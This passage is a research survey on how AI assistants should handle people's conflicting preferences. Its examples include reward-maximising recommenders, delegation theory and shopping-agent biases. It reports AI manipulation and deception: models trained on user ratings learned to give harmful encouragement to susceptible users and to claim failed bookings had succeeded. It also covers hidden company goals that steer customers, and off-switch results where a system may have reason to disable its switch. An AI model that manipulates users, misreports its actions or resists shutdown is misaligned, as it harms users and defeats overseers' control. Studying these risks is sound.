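| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Some votes moved the other way. For instance, Claude Sonnet's votes on the minimum wage matched its default slightly less often when it acted as a trustee.

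On topics where experts agree, trustees generally voted with them more often. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, mainly because its answers about tariffs and modified food varied with the wording.

The shift was much larger for some voters than for others. On contested policies, the share of votes that matched the default rose from 19% to almost 62% among Republicans but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% among people who earned less than $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those who earned more than $100,000. On policies where experts agree, the share of Republicans' votes that matched the experts' view also rose, from 68% to 87%.

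Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off. Delegates preserve what people want but copy their errors, while trustees make better-informed decisions where there is good evidence but impose the model's views where there is not. The claim that trustees impose the model's views is well supported. The claim that they make better-informed decisions is less certain, because every model's default already matched the expert view on the topics where experts agree. A shift towards the experts was therefore also a shift towards the default, and separating the two would require topics on which a model's default is wrong.

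There is also some reason to doubt that the trustee votes depended much on the individual. GPT-4o's trustee votes matched its default for 100% of people, after rounding, on five of the ten contested policies in the published results, including universal healthcare and eating less meat. A hundred people with different incomes and beliefs probably don't all have the same long-term interest in eating less meat. Even a correct expert consensus may be about what is good for a country, rather than for each person in it. For example, a tariff that makes a country poorer can still save a particular steelworker's job.

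Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes or whether the trustees served real interests. Models newer than those tested might also use a biography better. Even so, the results suggest a danger in giving authority to someone's long-run self. The assistant can't consult Nadia's long-run self at six in the morning, so it has to estimate what that self would want. If its estimate mostly reflects a general opinion about early rising, the assistant will give everyone the same advice and present it as each person's own deeper wish. Fulay and colleagues say developers should at least tell users when a system acts as a trustee.

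### What the assistant should do at six

The four approaches agree about more of Nadia's morning than their disagreements suggest. The table shows what each would most naturally recommend:

| Situation at six | Remove mistakes | Rank only where choices agree | Side with the planner | Follow the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it is Saturday | Tell her it is Tuesday | Tell her it is Tuesday | Tell her it is Tuesday | Tell her it is Tuesday |
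| She knows it is Tuesday and asks for another hour | Depends on her other attitudes | No answer | Keep waking her | Remind her, then let her sleep |
| The same, but on Monday she said to ignore her protests | Probably keep waking her | No answer | Keep waking her | Keep waking her, within agreed limits |

All of them allow the assistant to correct a false belief before acting on a request that rests on it. They also allow it to rule out noon and to ask Nadia on Monday what to do if she protests, although Bernheim and Rangel would treat her answer as one more choice, not as a final ruling. A developer can build all of this without deciding which of Nadia's choices shows what she really wants.

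The approaches give different answers when she is awake, understands the situation and still wants to sleep. If the assistant follows her evening plan, it has to overrule her, and the only justification is the assumption that she judges better in the evening. For a single hour of sleep, it seems right to let her decide at six unless she clearly arranged otherwise, since she is the one who has to get up and she can ask for a stricter alarm tomorrow.

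## Could a system exploit people's biases or change what they want?

Nadia, who asks for an early alarm and then wants to sleep in, gives everything after the present moment half its value. Knowing this can help an assistant get her out of bed, but it can also help a shop sell her things she will regret. Suppose a subscription brings her enjoyment worth 3 on the day it starts and costs her 5 later in the month. If the shop asks her to decide on the spot that day, the subscription is worth 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 to her, so she buys it. If the shop asks the day before, it is worth 0.5 × (3 − 5) = −1 and she declines, so the shop earns more by asking on the spot.

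Any system that models people's biases in order to correct them acquires knowledge that someone could use to exploit those biases. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only people's values has to offer them something they value to get their cooperation, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can get the same cooperation without giving them anything.

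### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one video a day for a user from 1,000 new ones. Its goal is to get the user to watch the video to the end. Each video has five features related to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers, which describe what they enjoy and which tricks work on them. The probability that the user finishes the video is

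$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

Here Δ*_R* is the distance between the video's preference features and the user's, and Δ*_p* is the corresponding distance for irrationalities. A closer match on either makes the user more likely to finish the video, but only a closer match on preferences makes it more valuable to them. A finished video is worth 10 − 100Δ*_R*² to the user, and whatever else they would have done is worth 0.

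Four versions of the system have the same goal but start with different knowledge. A fifth, for comparison, picks the video that best fits the user's preferences:

| What the system knows at the start | What it aims for | Videos finished | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finished videos | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative, moving towards −2.4 |
| Preferences | Finished videos | More than with no knowledge | Smallest loss at first, moving towards −2.4 |
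| Irrationalities | Finished videos | Same as with preferences | Largest loss at first, moving towards −2.4 |
| Both | Finished videos | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Both | The user's enjoyment | About 46% | About +3 |

Gorman and Armstrong base their warning on a result about systems that try to get people to finish videos. Knowing users' preferences helps such a system as much as knowing their irrationalities, but a system that starts out knowing their irrationalities does them more harm.

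The result depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the system's goal is fixed and differs from the user's. The last two systems in the table have the same knowledge, but one leaves users 2.4 worse off and the other leaves them 3 better off, so in this model the goal matters more than the knowledge.

Another assumption is that tricks such as cliffhangers affect whether people finish a video exactly as much as preferences do. If cliffhangers hardly worked, knowing who falls for them would be of little use.

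The third assumption is the value of the user's time. A 77% chance of finishing means the two squared distances add to about 0.26. By symmetry, half of that comes from preferences, so a finished video is worth about 10 − 13 = −3. If users' other options were less valuable, and a finished video was worth 15 − 100Δ*_R*², the same video would be worth about +2. The system that aims for finished videos would then leave users better off than no system, though still worse off than one that aims for their enjoyment.

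### Can developers keep a system ignorant of biases?

All four systems that aim for finished videos end up with roughly the same results, including the one that started with no knowledge, because they learn which tricks work from what the user finishes. Gorman and Armstrong also tried a version that learned one of the user's ten numbers each time the user rejected a video, to represent a system that understands what its data means. It soon overtook the systems that started out knowing only the user's preferences or only their irrationalities. In this model, withholding knowledge of biases therefore delays the harm but does not prevent it.

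A delay could still be valuable. Gorman and Armstrong are partly concerned with systems whose goals developers are still correcting. They think a system that becomes powerful before the developers finish might resist further correction, so it should learn as much as possible about people's values before it learns how to influence them.

They therefore recommend that systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases and working out values from behaviour. It is unclear how a system would do this. Armstrong had already helped to prove that behaviour does not reveal values without further assumptions, and he and Gorman consider people's statements inadequate too. They suggest that developers supply the missing assumptions as labelled examples, but accept that a full list would be too complex to write by hand.

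### Language models that learned whom to manipulate

Language models can also learn people's weaknesses without anyone describing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These users talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about a harmful activity, or asked political questions.

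The models had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds of training on user ratings, they were encouraging harmful behaviour in users who rewarded encouragement. They also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, because users rated error messages badly and could not see what the model had done.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the personal conversations susceptible. Even when only 2% of all users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else appropriately. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify, but Williams and colleagues report that the result also held without this hint.

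Targeting makes the problem hard to notice. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. In the personal conversations, adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often worked better, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

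These users were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to reward bad behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to find and exploit susceptible people, but not that any company's product has done so. ChatGPT's flattery was a real case of a related problem, though OpenAI did not report that the flattery targeted particular users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They told the models to stay truthful and measured five kinds of harmful behaviour, such as misrepresenting a product. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. Some of the percentage increases make the change sound larger than it was. Disinformation on social media had the biggest increase, 189%, but that was a rise from 1.7% of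 posts to 4.8%.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). What the model had learned from simulated customers therefore worked on real ones. But El and Zou did not examine whether the preferred descriptions misled people, so some of the improvement may simply have been better writing.

### The same model with a different goal

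A company that uses a language model to advise customers can give the model a goal that the customers never see. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how 15 models respond to such goals. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without a goal, then instructed it to promote the other one.

In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Given no goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it used her lack of money as a reason to take it.

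The nine models with publicly available weights pushed the company's option in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal and 54.1% when they had one. Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a reply used the customer's situation to pressure her. Having a goal increased this rate by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for other customers. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were slightly less likely to face such pressure than those who said they knew more.

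One sentence from the company was enough to make these models use what they had already learned about human weaknesses. But one model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever its instructions. This suggests that developers can build a model that mostly refuses such goals, though Jiang and colleagues do not establish why this one did.

The customers in this experiment were also scripted. For evidence about real people, Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sabour and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also tested real participants, in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. It measured separately how often a model used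 manipulative tactics and how well they worked. Developers need both measures, because a model that rarely uses such tactics could still be very effective when it does.

### Telling exploitation from help

Showing Nadia an advert may inform her or exploit her, and her purchase looks the same either way. In an appendix to their impossibility proof, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a way to tell the difference. They say that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where she will choose badly by her own lights. The measure is regret:

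$$\mathrm{Reg}(a)=\max_b V_R(b)-V_R(a)$$

*V_R*(*a*) is the value, according to her utility function *R*, of what she will do if the system takes action *a*. The first term is the value of what she would do after the system's best alternative, *b*.

Suppose Nadia's neglect of the future is a bias. She buys the subscription if the shop asks her on the spot, ending up with 3 − 5 = −2, but declines if it asks the day before, ending up with 0. Asking on the spot has a regret of 2, so it overrides her preferences. An advert telling her about a cheaper subscription she would be glad to have would have no regret.

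The calculation needs a model of her bias, because a shop that assumed she always buys what she wants would value the purchase at 0.5 and find nothing wrong. The test can therefore only be as good as that model's assumptions.

The definition is also very broad. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it has no natural zero, so a system that could make Nadia choose better but doesn't also overrides her preferences. Under the same definition, a system that forced her to choose perfectly would not count as overriding them. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". They also take Milli and colleagues' case against blind obedience further, concluding that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

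Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that detectors also need information about people's weaknesses. They trained programs to classify, from a reply alone, whether it exploited the customer's situation or argued from the merits of the option. The best were right 79% of the time, compared with at most 62% on average for language models without this training. Guessing would have scored 50%. The programs did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data. They also often failed to identify whether a company had set the goal when the company had told its assistant to hide it.

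### When the system changes what someone wants

Nadia's assistant did not cause either of her conflicting requests, but some systems change what people want. In those cases, even a perfect model of someone's current preferences may not be enough to work out how to serve them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier preference and her later one.

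Suppose a developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. By the time she asks for fast food, she has stopped worrying and is satisfied with it. She is not giving in to temptation, so correcting for temptation would not help. But she would have been horrified to learn at the start what the assistant would do.

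To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues give a person a different utility function for each state of mind she could be in. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates this at −100 before he believes and 100 afterwards. Over three steps, the ratings he gives at the time add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises them will convert him. What the system does depends on whose ratings count:

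| Whose ratings count | Does the system convert Bob? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Yes, if it plans at least three steps ahead | It gains by changing him |
| Bob's at the end | Yes, even in one step | His earlier wishes count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | No | If he starts as a believer, it keeps him one |
| Those of a Bob the designer selects | Depends on the selection | The designer has to decide which Bob is right |
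| Those of every possible Bob, who must all find the result at least as good as doing nothing | No | It may never be able to act |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each one either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They see correcting for cognitive biases as a case where the designer selects the right version of the person. RLHF resembles using Bob's ratings at the end, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them.

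Making a system plan less far ahead prevents only some kinds of influence. It rules out slow campaigns of persuasion but not clickbait, which works in a single step. Only a system that looks further ahead would take into account that clickbait erodes users' trust. Ignoring influence does not help either. Carroll and colleagues argue that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences whether or not anyone intends it.

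### Limiting the change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape preferences and propose limits on how they do it. They argue that people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, and partly form them through their interactions with people and tools. They would let a system improve someone's well-being only in ways that meet five constraints:

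- It does not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She does not regret the result when she looks back on it.
- It does not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It does not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

For the third constraint, they compare her preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as little or no intervention by the system:

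$$\sum_t d\big(\theta_t,\theta_t^{0}\big)\le B$$

Here θ*_t* is her expected preference state at time *t* with the system, θ*_t*⁰ is her expected preference state at that time under the baseline, *d* is the distance between them, and *B* is the most change the system may cause in total. A second limit applies to the change at each step.

The case of the woman who stopped worrying about fast food shows why one constraint would not be enough. The assistant passes the second test because she doesn't regret the change. It would probably fail the third if she would have kept worrying without it, and it would fail the fourth if it had reassured her by understating the risks to her health. The fourth test looks the most useful here because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether her earlier or later preference should count. But an assistant would pass it if it left her beliefs accurate and only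 made her care less about her health.

Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, the distance and the size of the limits, and they have not tested the constraints on people. They also recognise that limiting change can be wrong when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. A smoker who asks an assistant to help her quit wants it to cause a large change. Teachers also change what students care about, so Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for an educational system.

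Checking these limits would require a detailed model of the woman's preferences and beliefs, and of how they would have developed without the assistant. Gorman and Armstrong would consider much of that knowledge dangerous for a system with the wrong goal to have. But the assistant does not have to hold all of it. Jiang and colleagues designed their detectors for outside auditors, such as a consumer protection body or a browser extension on the customer's side. These auditors have nothing to sell her and could look for exploitation.

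## When is it reasonable to hand over a decision?

People often hand decisions to someone whose aims differ from their own. A client lets a financial adviser invest her savings although she would rather not pay the fees, and a patient follows the advice of a doctor who spends less time on her case than she would like. Both are reasonable if the expert's knowledge helps them more than the difference in aims harms them. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI systems in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They argue that researchers have done a lot of work on aligning these systems with people's values, but much less on deciding when a system is aligned enough to use.

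### Accuracy, alignment and reach

The framework compares what a person expects to get by choosing for herself with what she expects if an agent chooses for her. The result depends on the agent's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its alignment (how closely its utility function matches hers) and its reach (which options it has). She may be unsure about all three.

Their simplest example isolates accuracy. In terms of lunch, suppose the office worker can order from a Thai restaurant or a noodle bar. One of them will deliver on time and the other an hour late, and she has no idea which. A punctual lunch is worth 1 to her and a late one −1, so if she chooses for herself she can expect 0. The agent wants what she wants but has better information:

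| On time today | Agent's probability that it is the Thai restaurant | Agent's estimate for Thai | Agent's estimate for noodles | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai restaurant | 80% | 0.6 | −0.6 | Thai, worth 1 |
| Noodle bar | 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 | Noodles, worth 1 |

Delegating therefore yields 1 and choosing alone yields 0. The agent is never certain, but it favours the correct option in both cases, so it gets every order right.

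Some misalignment would do no harm here. Suppose the Thai restaurant pays a commission that adds *c* to the agent's estimate for Thai food. On a day when the noodle bar is punctual, the agent compares −0.8 + *c* for Thai food with 0.8 for noodles, so it still orders noodles unless *c* exceeds 1.6. With a larger commission it orders Thai food every day, and she does no better than she would by guessing.

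In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the harm from misalignment outweighs the benefit of accuracy. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob learns one of the values that is not in the box. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But half the time he gets 4 more than she does from opening the box, and half the time 3 less. He therefore sometimes makes the wrong choice for her, both in opening the box and in leaving it closed. Her average falls to 1.92, slightly less than she gets on her own, so she should keep the decision.

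Delegating can change the result even if the person and the delegate agree about everything, because the delegate may have greater reach. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67, and Bob has access to those three plus two more that average 2.5 and 5. If every box is equally likely to come up and both refuse the bad one, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90. Bob could charge Alice 1.20 per box and she would still gain by delegating. Greater reach can also be dangerous, because an AI system may have options that a person lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may enter high-stakes automated negotiations that the person would never have faced.

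### One kind of decision or every kind

Being willing to delegate any decision at all is much more demanding. If the agent shares the person's values, this requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X)\ge t\big]\ \ge\ t \quad\text{for every } X \text{ and } t$$

Here *X* is any quantity she cares about, 𝔼(*X*) is the agent's estimate of it, and 𝔼_π is her own expectation. Whenever she learns that the agent's estimate is at least *t*, her own expectation must then be at least *t* too. The lunch agent meets this condition for any decision that depends only on which restaurant is punctual.

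If the agent's values may differ from hers, she also has to agree with its preferences. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the agent must prefer every option she would prefer after learning what it believes and wants. Even a commission of 0.1 on Thai food breaks this condition, because on some day the noodles will be better by 0.05 and the agent will still send Thai food.

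She can hand over one kind of decision on much weaker terms. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she does not yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate either 60% or 40%, and she considers it far too cautious. She is sure that it will rain if the agent's estimate is 60% and stay dry if it is 40%. She would disagree with the agent about many tickets, but it never does worse than she would:

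| Price of ticket | She chooses alone | Agent chooses | She hears the agent's estimate, then chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 20 cents | 20 cents | 35 cents |
| 45 cents | 5 cents | 27.5 cents | 27.5 cents |
| 50 cents | 0 | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 90 cents | 0 | 0 | 5 cents |

She would do better still by treating the agent as an adviser, as shown in the last column, which is not part of the original example. Delegation is worth it only if the effort of listening to the advice and deciding for herself outweighs that improvement.

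### If the person is inconsistent

All of this assumes that the person and the agent both maximise expected utility with consistent beliefs and preferences. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds, but defend the assumption as a benchmark for rational delegation. They add that if delegating everything to a transparent and rational agent is hard to justify, delegating everything to an opaque one must be harder to justify. This is a good defence of their negative result, but it is less helpful to a real person deciding whether to delegate her choice of lunch.

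An inconsistent person has more to gain from delegating, because she does worse on her own than the framework assumes. The man who bought doughnuts on eight days out of ten lost 1.29 per lunch, measured by his own preferences. An agent that lost 1 per lunch would be noticeably misaligned, but he would still do better by delegating to it than by choosing for himself.

The framework scores an agent against a single utility function, which an inconsistent person doesn't have. On Monday evening Nadia wants to get up at six the next morning, but at six she wants to sleep. An assistant that always wakes her is worth having by her evening preference but not by her morning one, and measuring its accuracy or reach won't settle which preference to use. She may also misjudge the agent, because people are not reliably better than chance at telling which of two agents represents them better. The safest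 decisions to hand over are therefore those where the agent does better than she would by both preferences, such as finding out which train will be late.

### Asking first

An agent that is unsure what someone wants can propose an action and wait for her answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when it has reason to. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it does not know *U*. The robot's only aim is to make her better off, and it has three choices:

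- It can act without asking, which is worth *U*.
- It can propose the action and wait. She either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If a person never makes mistakes, a robot that waits for her approval never does worse than one that acts without asking or switches itself off, because she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her, waiting is strictly better. The robot then has a reason not to disable its off switch, even if it is fairly confident that she will approve.

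Her mistakes reduce the value of asking. Suppose the lunch agent is considering a weekly vegetable box that is worth either 4 or −4 to the office worker, and that she gives the wrong answer at the same rate in both cases. These are the expected values:

| | Agent 75% sure the box is good | Agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Order without asking | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Ask, and she never errs | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Ask, and she errs 10% of the time | 2.6 | 3.4 |
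| Ask, and she errs 25% of the time | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Ask, and she errs 40% of the time | 1.4 | 2.2 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, an AI agent should ask a person only if that person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

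$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Δ is how much better waiting for the person's decision is than the best alternative. π(*U*) is the probability that she allows an action worth *U* to her, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better for her. *P*(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her answers reflect her interests. The second term is what she would lose if she overruled the robot's best guess at random.

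A developer cannot simply make the agent as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, exaggerated uncertainty increased the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, because it chose worse actions to propose. The loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Questions also take time, which the table does not include, so an agent that asks several about each lunch may save no time.

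#### When the mistakes are systematic

The errors in this model are softmax noise again, so she mostly goes wrong when little is at stake. Temptation can cause errors even when more is at stake. Suppose the man's agent assigns equal probability to temptation adding 0.5 or 3 to the appeal of doughnuts. Doughnuts are then either 0.89 better for him than the café or 1.61 worse, which makes them 0.36 worse on average. If the agent proposes doughnuts at noon, he accepts 80% of the time in both cases, so his answer doesn't help the agent tell which is true. Asking leaves him 0.29 worse off on average than going straight to the café.

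If the agent asks the night before, away from the smell, he accepts 71% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. Asking at that time leaves him 0.18 better off than always going to the café. The same question is useless at noon, but the agent can account for this only if its designers have already decided that the pull he feels then is a temptation rather than a preference.

Later work has varied the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn a person's utility function from her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. She chose almost at random when two options were nearly equal. They again found that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a person and an AI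 system that each know things the other does not, and proves that the system may then have reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, she might reject a lunch agent's order from a new restaurant because she has not heard that her usual one has closed, although the agent could simply tell her.

### When to depart from an order

Sometimes the person has already told the agent what to do. Milli and colleagues study a robot that infers a person's preferences from her orders. They measure the benefit of disobedience by the "autonomy advantage", the expected value of what the robot does minus the expected value of what she ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. If the person never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys. If she does, a robot with the right model eventually follows her orders only when they are the best available.

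"Should Robots Be Obedient?" simulated a robot that could disobey a person's orders if it inferred that the person wanted something else. People who made more mistakes had more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the gain took longer to appear because their orders were worse evidence of what they wanted.

How the robot estimates a person's preferences affects how it treats her early orders. One version uses the single utility function that best explains her orders so far. It follows her first order as long as some utility function in its model makes that order the best choice, and it behaves the same way even if it is wrong about how noisy her orders are. Another version averages over all the utility functions she might have. This is the best method if the model is right, but the robot may not follow her first order, and its behaviour may change if it is wrong about the noise.

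Neither version is safe if the model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the office worker orders from an expensive, slow restaurant with unhealthy food because a friend runs it. If the agent's model allows only for her wanting lunch to be cheap, quick and healthy, no utility function in the model can explain the order. The agent would treat it as a mistake and order something else on the first day. Milli and colleagues simulated a check for missing features, during which the robot obeyed ten orders. The check improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. An agent that overestimates temptation would also correct orders it should obey, but it would pass this check.

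### The agent's own biases

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses the best option according to its beliefs and aims, but real shopping agents don't do this consistently. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES, which showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one for a typical person. The products came from eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. The researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional labels across 500 versions of each page.

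The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The first row follows from the study's published estimates:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
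| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

For Claude and GPT-4.1, placing an item in the top row offset roughly a doubling of its price. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, while Claude preferred the middle two. Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

Some errors were unambiguous. When all eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the higher-rated one 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. The newest models almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand, so they were much more dependable when the customer had said what mattered.

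Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people. Their system, ABxLab, alters the pages of a shopping site before an agent sees them. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models chose between two similar products, and in some trials one product had a nudge under its title, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people each made 50 of the same choices. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a product was chosen, for people and four of the models:

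| Who chose | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased. This is clearly right about the order in which products appeared, since GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the first one it saw. But preferring a cheaper or better-rated product is not a mistake when the customer has given no other instructions. The average effects among people may be small partly because their tastes differ, and with so few participants only the effect of nudges was statistically significant. The most persuasive nudge was a statement that the product was a top pick of the review site Wirecutter, which would be useful information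 if true.

More worryingly, the agents used information about the customer crudely. When Cherep and colleagues added a sentence such as "The user is on a tight budget", the agents focused on that consideration and largely ignored the others. Someone who mentions money to her lunch agent might get the cheapest meal on the menu, however bad it is.

Experiments with AI shopping agents suggest that delegation can replace one set of errors with another. The smell of doughnuts does not tempt an agent, but a badge on a web page may sway it more than it would sway a person. An agent's errors are also easier to exploit because so many customers use the same agent. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to shopping agents, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points on average, depending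 on the agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one added 23.6 points.

The biases can also change without the customer noticing. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. All of these models are at least a year old, so current agents may have different or weaker biases. Neither experiment tested whether agents chose better overall than the people they might replace. ACES had no human participants, and in ABxLab nobody knew which product would have suited a particular person.

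### What people want to hand over

In a survey run from April to July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of each task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Household tasks and personal finance each averaged just under 2.1, physical health 1.95 and mental health 1.51. Respondents chose to hand over the whole task in only 15% of answers, and none of it in 16%.

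Answers differed more than the averages show. In personal finance, 17% of answers gave the AI everything and 19% gave it nothing. For mental health and emotional support, 32% gave it nothing.

People who trusted the AI more were willing to delegate more of the task to it, as Herrmann and colleagues' framework would suggest. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an increase of almost half a point in how much they would delegate. People were also willing to delegate more if they expected to save money or had used AI for the same task. Privacy worries varied a lot between tasks but did not predict willingness to delegate after adjusting for the other factors.

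People who wanted at least some automation also described how it should work. Some wanted to approve the final commitment themselves. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this combination of delegated work and retained control, but people explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of answers. They asked for help or collaboration of some kind in 66% of answers and for the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%, with both requests appearing in many answers. The balance depended on the task. People asked the AI to do the task in 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, while they described working with it in 92% of answers about support in emotional distress.

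The respondents had all used AI and 62% had a positive view of it, so Americans in general would probably delegate less. The respondents were also judging hypothetical systems. On average they trusted a human worker, or a human working with an AI, more than an AI agent alone.

People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it, even after the analysis allowed for trust and expected savings. Herrmann and colleagues leave this out of their examples because they consider only the results of a decision. Someone who enjoys choosing her lunch loses that pleasure even if the agent always orders the right one.
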